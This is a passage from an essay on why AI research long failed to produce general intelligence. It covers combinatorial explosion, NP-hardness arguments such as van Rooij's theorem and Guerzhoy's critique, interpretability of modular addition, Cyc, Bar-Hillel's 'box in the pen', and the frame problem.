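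His real example is Judea Pearl's work on graphical models, which represent how events make one another more or less probable. If your burglar alarm goes off, there has probably been a burglary, but if you then learn that there was a small earthquake, there probably hasn't. Researchers had invented dozens of logics to handle such changes of mind, which probability handles directly. Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes are independent, that each happens on one night in a thousand, and that the alarm rings whenever either happens and never otherwise. When the alarm rings, the probability of a burglary is about one half. When you learn of the earthquake, it drops back to one in a thousand, because the earthquake fully explains the alarm.

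The researchers in the parable struggle because they use lookup tables, a bad method for arithmetic, and not because arithmetic is especially hard. Yudkowsky also made the stronger claim that researchers would not find a good method until they understood the problem. The parable gives little support for this, because arithmetic has a short solution and his readers already understand it. Intelligence might be more like Minsky's collection of tricks, with no single rule like carrying to discover.

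### Networks that learned to add

The strongest objection to the parable is that some of the ideas it ridicules worked. The developers of language models combined three of the twelve proposals: neural networks, text from the Web, and far more computing power than researchers had in 2007. They did not first work out how people understand language, and they still can't fully explain how the models do it. Minsky had already complained that some early enthusiasts for neural networks were pleased not to understand how their machines worked.

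*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* concedes much of this. It says that recent progress came from finding ways to "grow" AIs, not from understanding intelligence more deeply, and that attempts to understand it led to years of dead ends. It adds that evolution produced intelligence by blind search. So a process can find a method that works without anyone knowing beforehand that it will.

Yudkowsky could still reply that somebody or something had to find the structure of the problem, and that training found it where people had not. This would preserve his point about lookup tables but not his advice to researchers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can test this reply, because they try to work out what a trained network computes. They look for circuits, which *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes as small sets of components that together carry out a particular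 function. To find circuits, they often change part of a network's internal activity and see how its output changes.

They have had the most success with small networks trained on modular addition, which works like a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to compute such sums as rotations. Nine is a turn of 270 degrees and five is a turn of 150, which together make 420 degrees. That is one full turn plus 60 degrees, which is two o'clock.

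The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two angles with formulas such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The network does this on several circles at once, using a method that nobody gave it. A step from one number to the next is a small turn on one circle and a larger turn on another, so neighbouring numbers that are hard to tell apart on the first circle can be far apart on the second.

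*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) tested whether networks depend on such patterns, using small models that learned modular addition and subtraction in two artificial languages. The researchers removed all variation in part of a model's activity except five wave-like (Fourier) components. These components were enough to preserve the model's solution and were necessary for it to perform well. The experiment did not show that the models used the same frequencies or the same complete circuit for both languages. In another small model, *Assign and Add* (2026) found evidence that one circuit added numbers whether they appeared directly or as the values of variables.

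These results support Yudkowsky's reply, since training found a compact method that exploits the structure of the problem. But modular addition is a tiny problem with a neat solution, and the evidence from large language models is less clear. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that their internal representations of numbers also break down into Fourier components, and that earlier researchers had found recognisable circuits for addition. But it also found that models with similar-looking representations can differ fundamentally in how those representations work. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites one study that concludes language models add using trigonometry, and another that concludes they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics".

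If the second description is closer, the models resemble Minsky's account of meaning more than the solution to Yudkowsky's parable. The book's supplement allows for something like this, suggesting that ChatGPT may have no short and complete description because the machinery behind one behaviour could be spread over a thousand places. The supplement still maintains that people can understand intelligence in principle, and that building a superhuman system without that understanding would be dangerous. That may be right, but it differs from the 2007 claim that researchers who didn't understand the problem would fail to solve it.

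### Overconfidence

Mitchell also blamed a poor understanding of intelligence, but mainly for bad predictions. In her view, it is one reason why AI has repeatedly gone from great optimism to disappointment and lost funding. She quotes a warning from 1984 by the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who imagined funding collapsing after self-driving vehicles failed to appear. About five years later, funding did dry up, though not because of cars. She traced the overconfidence to four fallacies:

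- **Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.** People treated Deep Blue as a first step toward general AI. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.
- **Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.** People don't notice how much work their brains do when they see, walk or talk, so they expect machines to find these things easy too.
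- **Wishful mnemonics.** McDermott's phrase describes names that assume what a researcher has to prove. If a programmer calls a routine "UNDERSTAND", people may believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Mitchell made the same complaint about benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension", on which machines could score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts.
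- **Intelligence is all in the brain.** Mitchell thought that AI researchers had mostly ignored evidence that thinking depends on the body and emotions.

The first two help explain why Simon and others expected so much from programs that did algebra and proved theorems. They don't explain why the next programs failed, because a forecast can be too optimistic whether the problem is hard or the method is bad. Not knowing what a task requires can make people too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. In 2021, Mitchell listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and within a few years language models could converse fluently on almost any subject, though she had not predicted how long it would take.

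Only the last fallacy points to a possible hard obstacle. If understanding a story required a body, no program that learned only from text could do it, however good its method. Language models have learned a great deal about language without bodies, which counts against the strongest version of this idea. But they learned it from people who had bodies and wrote about what they saw and did, so the models may have relied on human experience.

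## Arguments from the limits of computation

Yudkowsky thought AI researchers lacked an insight that somebody could have had. Other critics have argued that no insight would be enough. If general intelligence requires more computational steps than any computer could carry out, changing methods won't help, and we should expect the stall.

### Combinatorial explosion

Many early programs worked by search. The program lists the steps it could take, then the steps it could take after each of those, and continues until it finds a solution. With b choices at each of d steps, there are bᵈ sequences to check. A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that checks a million sequences a second would need these times:

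| Moves ahead, counting both players | Sequences | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 87 years |

A computer a million times faster would see fewer than four moves further in the same time.

The same thing can happen with stories. If a program like Rieger's draws ten inferences from every statement, then ten more from each of those, and so on, the sixth round alone produces a million statements from one sentence. Choosing which facts to use involves even more possibilities. Explaining Janet's remark about the paints takes about nine everyday facts. There are about 2.7 × 10²¹ ways to choose nine facts from 1,000, and about a billion times as many ways to choose nine from 10,000.

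This growth in the number of ways to combine facts was central to the Lighthill report. Britain's Science Research Council had asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's opinion of AI. After two months of reading and correspondence, Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the combinatorial explosion a "general obstacle" to building a system that organises itself around a large store of knowledge. The council published his report in 1973.

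His evidence came from several kinds of program. In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers had hoped that computers could prove theorems using procedures from mathematical logic, but the explosion quickly cancelled out the advantage of faster machines. Learning to recognise words from more and more speakers seemed feasible only for a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. Programs succeeded when programmers gave them a lot of knowledge about one subject, as with Heuristic DENDRAL, which inferred chemical structures from mass-spectrometer data. "General" problem-solving programs always performed disappointingly.

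Lighthill paid particular attention to chess because computer manufacturers had invested so much in it. The best programs played about as well as experienced amateurs at English county clubs. He gave most of the credit to the people who had designed the evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by features such as which pieces remain. The computer supplied speed and reliability. He concluded that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

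John McCarthy, who debated Lighthill on television in 1973, replied in a review of the report that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He was among the first to propose a partial remedy called alpha-beta pruning, which lets a chess program that has found one reply refuting a move skip the other replies. In the best case, when the program happens to try the strongest moves first, looking ten moves ahead requires examining about 105 million sequences instead of 2.8 × 10¹⁵, which takes less than two minutes instead of 87 years.

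McCarthy also objected to how Lighthill divided the field into automation, computer studies of the brain, and robot-building as a bridge between them. These categories left no place for what McCarthy considered the main scientific work of AI, the study of problem solving in its own right.

Pruning delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it, since the number of sequences still grows exponentially. Any method for a large problem therefore has to leave nearly all the possibilities unchecked, and in this sense the explosion is a hard obstacle. People can do this, presumably because they know which possibilities are worth considering. Programs could do it only with knowledge supplied by humans, which Lighthill thought was a serious setback for the more ambitious versions of AI. But this would matter only if machines could never get that knowledge any other way.

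He was right about the programs of 1972, but the pattern did not last. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which beat a leading conventional chess program after learning to evaluate positions by playing against itself. Speech-recognition programs learned large vocabularies from recordings and text. These programs needed far more computing power than anyone had in 1972, but they used it to learn what to ignore rather than check every combination.

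### What NP-hardness leaves open

Lighthill inferred an obstacle from past failures, whereas complexity theory, the study of how many steps problems require, offers proofs. Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

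NP-hard problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems that inspired the term "AI-complete". Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved this.

A standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether each letter in a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can be made true or false so that all the conditions hold. With n letters there are 2ⁿ combinations, and the problem is NP-hard when each condition has three letters. When each has two, a computer can solve it quickly. The condition "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true, so guessing the value of one letter can force the values of others. The program only has to follow these chains and look for contradictions.

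NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but typical instances may still be easy. Engineers can use satisfiability programs to check computer chip designs, solving problems that sometimes have more than a million variables, because the conditions have regularities that the programs can exploit.

An approximate answer may also be easy to find. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard, but a fast method always finds a trip at most one and a half times as long, provided that no detour between two cities is shorter than the direct route. For some other problems, even finding a rough approximation is NP-hard. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, rightly points out that results in complexity theory mostly concern how fully general solutions behave as problems grow without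 limit. But it goes too far in claiming that the theory has nothing practical to contribute on the limits of AI.

Learning from data is particularly difficult to connect with NP-hardness. A learner receives random samples, so its success depends on what the samples are usually like, while an NP-hardness proof concerns the worst possible input. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes this mismatch as a long-recognised difficulty in proving that statistical problems are hard.

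Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that learning efficient programs from samples is NP-hard, which had been an open question for decades. The proof translates other problems into this one by a procedure that makes random choices, so the result counts against fast learning only if even computers that make random choices cannot solve NP-hard problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe they cannot.

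### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), a team of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, used Hirahara's result to argue that general AI is out of reach. Their paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claims to prove that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that it would take an astronomical amount of time or other resources.

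They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who is trying to build a human-like program by machine learning. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many samples as needed from a distribution D, where each sample pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The formal problem is as follows. Given a size limit K and a way of sampling from D, find a program no longer than K for an algorithm A such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

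Here s is a situation, written as a string of n ones and zeros. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, such as 1/n² or 1/n³.

This is a very low bar. Suppose that one behaviour in four is human-like, that n is 100 and that the margin is 1/n². Then A has to choose a human-like behaviour in only 25.01 per cent of situations. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to find such an algorithm every time, as long as the probability of success is also non-negligible.

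The other conditions are also generous. The data contain no errors or bias, Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method anyone ever invents, and a suitable algorithm certainly exists. Van Rooij and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a computation. They call finding the program for it intractable, and their theorem would hold even if the program ran fast.

The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs, each made up of a string of ones and zeros and a one-digit answer. One of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program always predicts the answer, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. It follows from Hirahara's work that working out which is true is intractable. The proof then runs:

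1. Suppose that a fast learning method solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Give it samples from the puzzle, treating each string as a situation and each answer as a behaviour.
3. Test the program that it produces on fresh samples. Repeat the whole process enough times and keep the best program.
4. If this program does noticeably better than chance, a short program can predict the answers perfectly. If it doesn't, then almost certainly none can.
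5. The learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that goes wrong in exponentially many situations, however human it seems. They drew the same conclusion about language, reasoning and perception alone. They argued that building the parts one at a time wouldn't help, because a fast way of making and combining the parts would be a fast way of making the whole.

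Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the second step. D describes how people behave in Dr. Ingenia's problem, but in the proof it is whatever distribution the puzzle supplies, as long as a computer can sample from it in polynomial time. A method that learns from human behaviour might not learn from the puzzle, so it need not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the proof no longer reaches a contradiction.

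The proof does work if Dr. Ingenia's method has to learn from every such distribution. But then the theorem shows only that some easily computed functions can't be learned quickly from examples, which computer scientists have known, at least in outline, since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy's simplest illustration replaces human behaviour with the labelling of photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of images sorted by what they show. The same proof would then imply that learning to label these photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. It would also imply that learning to tell dark images from bright ones is intractable, although that is easy. The mistake is like calling a satisfiability problem hard without noticing that each of its clauses has only two literals, which makes it easy to solve.

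Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner could use. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, and people rarely produce strings of words that break every rule of grammar. A source could instead pair each string with the output of a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure designed to be impractical to reverse. A computer can sample from such a source quickly, but nobody knows how to learn from it. Guerzhoy used this example to answer van Rooij, who had thought it significant that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample from quickly. That condition excludes some distributions but admits many that have nothing to do with people.

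A defender could point out that people can carry out a scrambling procedure with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy also considered this point. The procedure may become much easier to learn if the data include the person's working, and the data might also contain computer code for it. If the data leave out a secret key on which the answer depends, no learner could succeed, but this would not be an interesting limit on intelligence.

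To repair the theorem, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that learning this behaviour in particular is hard. The proof would probably also have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learning method to prefer some patterns to others. The network that mastered ImageNet, for instance, was built on the assumption that small visual patterns can turn up anywhere in a picture. Children learn to behave like people, presumably because evolution has given them suitable biases. Engineers may never find biases that work as well, but the theorem doesn't show that they can't. Guerzhoy added that he had not proved the problem tractable.

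Van Rooij and colleagues also claimed that existing systems fail to meet even the low bar in the theorem. This is hard to believe of language models, which are far more likely than a program that picks words at random to continue a text as a person might. This does not refute the theorem, which concerns what happens as situations grow without limit and covers distributions unlike any human text. But the theorem alone is not enough to support their claim about existing systems.

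### Conversation as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, did not argue that finding the right program would take too long. They argued that there is no mathematical model of conversation for a program to use:

1. No mathematical model can capture how people behave in conversation.
2. A computer program would have to implement such a model, so no program can behave this way.
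3. A machine must be able to emulate human conversation to have general intelligence.
4. Therefore no machine can have general intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith gave three reasons for the claim about mathematical models. One is that conversation, like the climate or the workings of the brain, lacks the Markov property, which holds when the probability of a process's next state depends only on its present state. Conversations also depend on what happened earlier, as when Janet's remark means something different because she already wanted the paints. They held that no known kind of mathematical model fits a process without this property.

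They also argued that conversation varies as much as human culture does, so nobody could ever collect enough data. Machine learning can filter spam because people have sorted huge numbers of similar emails, but a trained filter makes mistakes on messages unlike its training examples. Finally, they argued that much of what speakers mean is implicit, so a program can't learn the right interpretations from transcripts alone. Charniak had faced the same difficulty with children's stories.

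The lack of a Markov property is not much of an obstacle. For any sequence of words w₁ to wₜ,

P(w₁, …, wₜ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

This follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds however far back the dependence goes. A language model estimates each of these probabilities from the preceding text, up to some maximum length. The estimates may be bad, especially where data are scarce, but then the problem is too little data, not the lack of a model.

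The comparison with the climate also assumes that a machine must predict what people will say. Friends talk without trouble even though they can't reliably predict each other's next sentence. A machine in a conversation needs to give a suitable reply, and there are usually many.

The claim about mathematical models became much harder to defend once language models could converse. Landgrebe and Smith had supported it with the record of dialogue programs from ELIZA in the 1960s to Siri and Alexa, writing that "nothing close to dialogue emulation" had resulted. They also thought that recent advances in machine learning had not changed this, and that methods successful in translation could not be extended to conversation. But whatever today's fluent language models lack, engineers built them by extending methods from translation and training them on very large amounts of text.

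Landgrebe and Smith had set a standard higher than fluency. They wanted a machine to discuss an open-ended variety of topics without people having to make any special effort because they were talking to a machine. For work such as processing insurance claims, it would have to understand documents with no more errors than a person makes. They expected machines to do well only in "highly restricted contexts", and they could reply that language models still fall short of the standard. But one would also expect this of a method that is still improving, so it can't show that success is impossible. They also couldn't easily argue instead that the machines aren't conscious, because the 2019 paper had set consciousness aside and asked only whether machines could interpret complex texts and hold conversations.

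*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, published in 2022 a few months before ChatGPT's release, bases the argument more directly on the brain. It argues that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, and that this is impossible because the brain is a complex system and mathematics can't model such systems well enough to predict them. Fluent chatbots are weaker evidence against this version, because a chatbot doesn't emulate a brain and the argument allows machines to do many things without brains. But the argument now depends on the premise that emulation is the only route to human-level intelligence. Language models count against this premise, at least for conversation, because their developers got them to converse without modelling the brain.

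### What the arguments forbid

These arguments differ in how much they would prevent anyone from building:

| Argument | What it forbids | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial explosion | Solving large problems by checking most of the possible combinations | Methods that use built-in or learned knowledge to ignore nearly all of them |
| NP-hardness, if the usual belief is right | A fast method that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly | Fast methods for many real instances, and good approximations for some problems |
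| Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, read as Guerzhoy reads it | One fast method that can learn from every distribution a short, efficient program could predict | Fast learning from human behaviour, if it has suitable structure |
| Van Rooij and colleagues' own conclusion | A machine, built by learning within the next few decades, that approximates human behaviour as situations become complex | Machines that seem human until someone tests them carefully |
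| Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 argument | A machine that can converse about anything as people do | Useful dialogue systems for narrow subjects |

A machine that understood stories as well as people do would be consistent with the combinatorial explosion, NP-hardness and Guerzhoy's reading of the theorem. It would contradict van Rooij and colleagues' own conclusion if it had learned this ability from data and still matched people as the stories became longer and less familiar. To refute Landgrebe and Smith, it would also have to discuss the stories with anyone who asked, whatever subject came up. A machine that failed either test would leave the question open, because its training might be at fault.

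## Common sense: how much a program must know and how it finds what is relevant

A program can avoid the combinatorial explosion if it has knowledge that lets it ignore nearly all the possibilities. For stories and conversation, most of that knowledge is common sense. People who blame the stall on missing common sense may mean that a program would have to know an enormous amount. They may also mean that even a program that knew enough would have trouble finding the few facts that matter. Adding knowledge to solve the first problem can make the second worse, because the program then has more irrelevant facts to rule out.

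### The box in the pen

The classic argument about how much a program must know comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, used the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. Suppose that "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Anyone who knows English picks the enclosure without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program would enable a computer to do the same.

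Bar-Hillel was answering the mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation. Weaver thought that anyone could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word by seeing enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a fountain pen. A program can't rely on which words tend to occur together, either. One that chooses the writing tool whenever the word "inkstand" is nearby will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

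His argument, an ancestor of the case for calling language AI-complete, runs roughly as follows:

1. To translate the sentence about the box, a program must choose the right meaning of "pen".
2. The neighbouring words don't settle the choice for a machine that knows nothing about the sizes of things.
3. Other sentences depend on other facts, and the facts that people know are, in a sense, infinite.
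4. Nobody can give a machine a "universal encyclopedia" of such facts.
5. So no machine will translate as well as a qualified person without human help, at least in the foreseeable future.

Bar-Hillel explained the third step with a room containing eight chairs. Anyone who knows that there are eight also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them, and Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might do the same. A few rules can generate endless facts, as the rule for carrying does in Yudkowsky's parable, so an infinite number of facts is not an obstacle by itself.

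Bar-Hillel thought nobody had a scheme for making a machine draw these inferences when a person would. The argument had shifted from how much people know to what is relevant. For example, a host with six guests notices that eight chairs are enough but doesn't consider that eight is less than nine thousand.

### What a child knows about string

Minsky thought the amount of common sense a program needs was large but manageable. *Commonsense-Based Interfaces* (Minsky, 2000) returns to the example of string, which you can pull with but not push with, and adds more of what a child knows about it. You have to open a box before you can put string in it. If you steal someone's string, the owner will be annoyed. So a child who knows about string also needs to know something about containers and property.

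Minsky guessed that perhaps a thousand common words each have links to thousands of other concepts, which makes millions of units of knowledge for language alone. Vision, hearing, handling objects and dealing with people would each need a store of similar size. He also offered an upper limit, based on his claim that no repeatable experiment had shown anyone learning more than about one bit every two seconds over a long period. At that rate, a person who never slept would learn about two megabytes a year, or forty megabytes by the age of twenty. If that is even roughly right, common sense would fit on a cheap memory card, though the estimate is crude and leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain.

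### Writing it all down

In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge in a form that a computer could reason with. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) argued that a program could not learn by reading until it knew enough to understand what it read. He saw no way around this except to "prime the pump" by writing roughly a million facts by hand, after which the program would begin to learn from text in the mid-1990s. He and Shepherd thought they had little chance of success.

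The facts were of a kind not found in any encyclopaedia. For example, people can't eat while they are asleep, and someone's nose is usually visible but their heart isn't. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain how Cyc's staff found common-sense facts. The staff read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's knowledge. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", it refers to the barn. So the staff recorded that horses have heads and barns have roofs. They then generalised the first fact to animals and added that a thing with a head normally has only one.

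They wrote each statement in a logical language called CycL. For example, "People love their children" becomes

∀x ∀y (person(x) ∧ parent(x, y) ⇒ loves(x, y)),

or "for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y." Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc could use this rule to work out whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The program needs several other facts:

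- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
- People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

The program assumes that the parent is not smiling and combines the facts two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. The daughter is the parent's child, so the parent loves her. The parent sees her walk, so the parent knows that she has accomplished something. The parent is therefore happy and smiling, which contradicts the assumption. The steps of the deduction also explain the answer, and they do so more generally than Charniak's demons or frames could. But parents don't always love their children or smile when they are happy, so the conclusion is very likely but not certain.

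Cyc's staff treated nearly all its facts as true by default, allowing for exceptions. For example, people can usually see each other's noses, but not in total darkness. The staff also sorted facts into contexts, so that vampires could exist in *Dracula* but not in the real world. Lenat's team first gave each fact a number for its certainty, but stopped because dozens of people were inventing numbers they couldn't justify. Cyc instead compared arguments for and against a conclusion.

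By 1995 the team had spent about 100 person-years entering about a million facts, which used about 100,000 basic concepts. Lenat and Marcus estimated that by 2023 the work had taken 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of facts and rules. *Cyc*, Liu's obituary for the project, gives totals of 30 million rules and 200 million dollars. That is less than seven dollars a rule and, if each of the 2,000 person-years was 2,000 working hours, about eight minutes a rule.

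Cyc did some useful things. Lenat described a prototype that checked personnel records and could detect that someone was apparently hired before being born. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc had found a possible case of insider dealing by inferring that two people knew each other, because an organisational chart showed they had once sat next to each other. Lenat and Marcus claimed that Cyc could almost instantly answer any of trillions of trillions of common-sense questions, such as how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had.

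But Cyc never began learning by reading on its own. In 2023, nearly thirty years after it was supposed to start, people were still checking each new fact by hand before it went in. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls its reception outside Lenat's company lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), Wolfram praised Cyc as a "magnificent experiment" but said he had never managed to use it.

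If the only obstacle had been the amount of knowledge, tens of millions of facts should have brought a program at least somewhat closer to a child's understanding of stories. Cyc was well past the size at which Lenat had expected it to start learning for itself, which weakens the argument that it was still too small.

### Hanson's defence of Cyc

The economist Robin Hanson defended Cyc in December 2008, twenty-four years after the project began, in an exchange with Yudkowsky reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky had written that Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc after building a far more interesting program, EURISKO, which could improve its own rules of thumb. Hanson replied that Lenat had learned from EURISKO that a program's design mattered less than people thought, and that programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Lenat had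 concluded that researchers should have been building up a shared store of knowledge instead of repeatedly starting from scratch. Hanson thought this was reasonable, and that anyone who admired EURISKO should take its inventor's conclusion seriously.

He conceded that Cyc seemed to contain only a small fraction of common sense and that it gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon. But no other source had anything like its size and range. If knowing a lot was nearly as important as Lenat believed, researchers on serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge, even into programs with quite different designs.

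Yudkowsky answered that Cyc had almost no knowledge to import. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless one and seeing what the program could still do, much as McDermott had suggested renaming "UNDERSTAND" as "G0034". Deep Blue would play chess just as well. Cyc might still be able to count, but its facts about Paris would not refer to anything, because only the programmers connected the name with a city. He called this "fake knowledge". He said you could train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but it would not know what the capital of France was, even though its brain was far more sophisticated than Cyc.

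Hanson replied that renaming every word a person heard or spoke would destroy that person's ability to converse, so the test couldn't show who had real knowledge. He also saw no reason to insist that a program match a chimpanzee's abilities first. He thought answering encyclopaedia questions might or might not be the best weak ability to start with.

The two men disagreed about what would happen next, and there is now some evidence on this. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson's post first appeared, quoted him as saying that AI able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AI able to use random human writing. Instead, language models learned from random human writing first, and their developers did not need Cyc. This is strong evidence against Hanson's estimate of Cyc's value, but much weaker evidence against his view that knowing a lot matters more than clever design.

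### Why Cyc's general reasoner never answered

The deduction about the smiling parent looks easy because someone has already picked out the six facts, but Cyc had to find them among tens of millions. Its general theorem prover could in principle combine any of these facts with any others, but was extremely slow. So Lenat's team added special-purpose reasoners, about twenty by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One handled chains such as "Austin is in Texas, which is in the United States" by working out all the links in advance. Cyc could then look up whether Austin was in the Milky Way without searching for a chain.

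Cyc used its general theorem prover only when everything else had failed. Lenat noticed that the prover had timed out on more than a million questions in a row, and the team switched it off about a decade before his 2023 paper. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the team showed Cyc's reasoning to people who could do the job quickly and asked how they avoided so many steps. The team often turned the answer into another special-purpose reasoner. This was sensible engineering, but people were still working out what was relevant for each kind of problem and giving the result to the program. In 2000, Minsky had listed the ability to find the right knowledge as a separate requirement, and he thought it would depend largely on analogies with remembered situations.

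### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had run into a small, exact version of the difficulty in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They wanted a program to reason about actions using logic. In their notation, roughly, result(a, s) is the situation that follows when someone performs action a in situation s. Suppose that Jack's toy box is in the kitchen, and the program has two rules:

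colour(box, result(paint red, s)) = red

place(box, result(carry to garden, s)) = garden

Jack paints the box red and then carries it to the garden. The program can deduce that the box is in the garden, but not that it is red. The first rule gives its colour just after Jack paints it, and neither rule gives its colour after he carries it. For all the program can tell, carrying a box turns it green. The programmer has to add another rule:

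colour(box, result(carry to garden, s)) = colour(box, s)

Painting needs a similar rule that the box stays where it is. McCarthy and Hayes had noticed the need for such rules when they had to add that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the telephone book. The frame problem is that with n actions and m properties, a programmer might need as many as m × n of these rules. A hundred actions and a thousand properties would need up to 100,000, nearly all of them for properties that the action doesn't change.

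The obvious remedy, a single rule that things stay the same unless something changes them, is harder to express than it sounds, as Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1987. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at a man. A program that assumes as few unexpected changes as possible should conclude that the man dies. But it could also conclude that the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and that the man lived. That version has no more changes than the first, so the rule gives the program no way to choose between them.

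In 1991 the logician Raymond Reiter published a neater solution, which built on the work of several others. For each property, the programmer writes one rule listing everything that can change it. The box is red after an action if the action painted it red, or if it was already red and the action didn't paint it another colour. Otherwise it isn't red. The number of rules grows with the number of properties, not with the number of properties multiplied by the number of actions. Reiter's method assumes that the list of causes is complete, which is more realistic for simple objects like toy boxes than for people. Where that assumption holds, writing the rules this way removes the difficulty, so the original frame problem was largely the result of using a method that didn't suit the problem.

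### When anything might matter

Philosophers applied the name to a larger problem. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Daniel Dennett imagined a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot has this information but hasn't worked out that moving the wagon would also move the bomb.

Its designers then build a robot that works out the consequences of its plans, but the bomb goes off just after the robot proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They decide that the next robot must tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. This one sits outside the room, apparently doing nothing. When they shout at it, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences it has found to be irrelevant, and then the bomb goes off.

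A program that checks every fact for relevance saves no time. But Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that no one can safely rule out any fact in advance, because a belief about one subject may support or undermine a belief about any other. Whether it is reasonable to accept something also depends on how well it fits with everything else a person believes.

Fodor later used this against the theory that all thought is computation. He argued that a computer responds at each step only to the symbols it is working on. It must therefore either consult everything it knows, which would take too long, or work with a small selection, which may leave out what matters. People seem to avoid both, and Fodor said he had no idea how.

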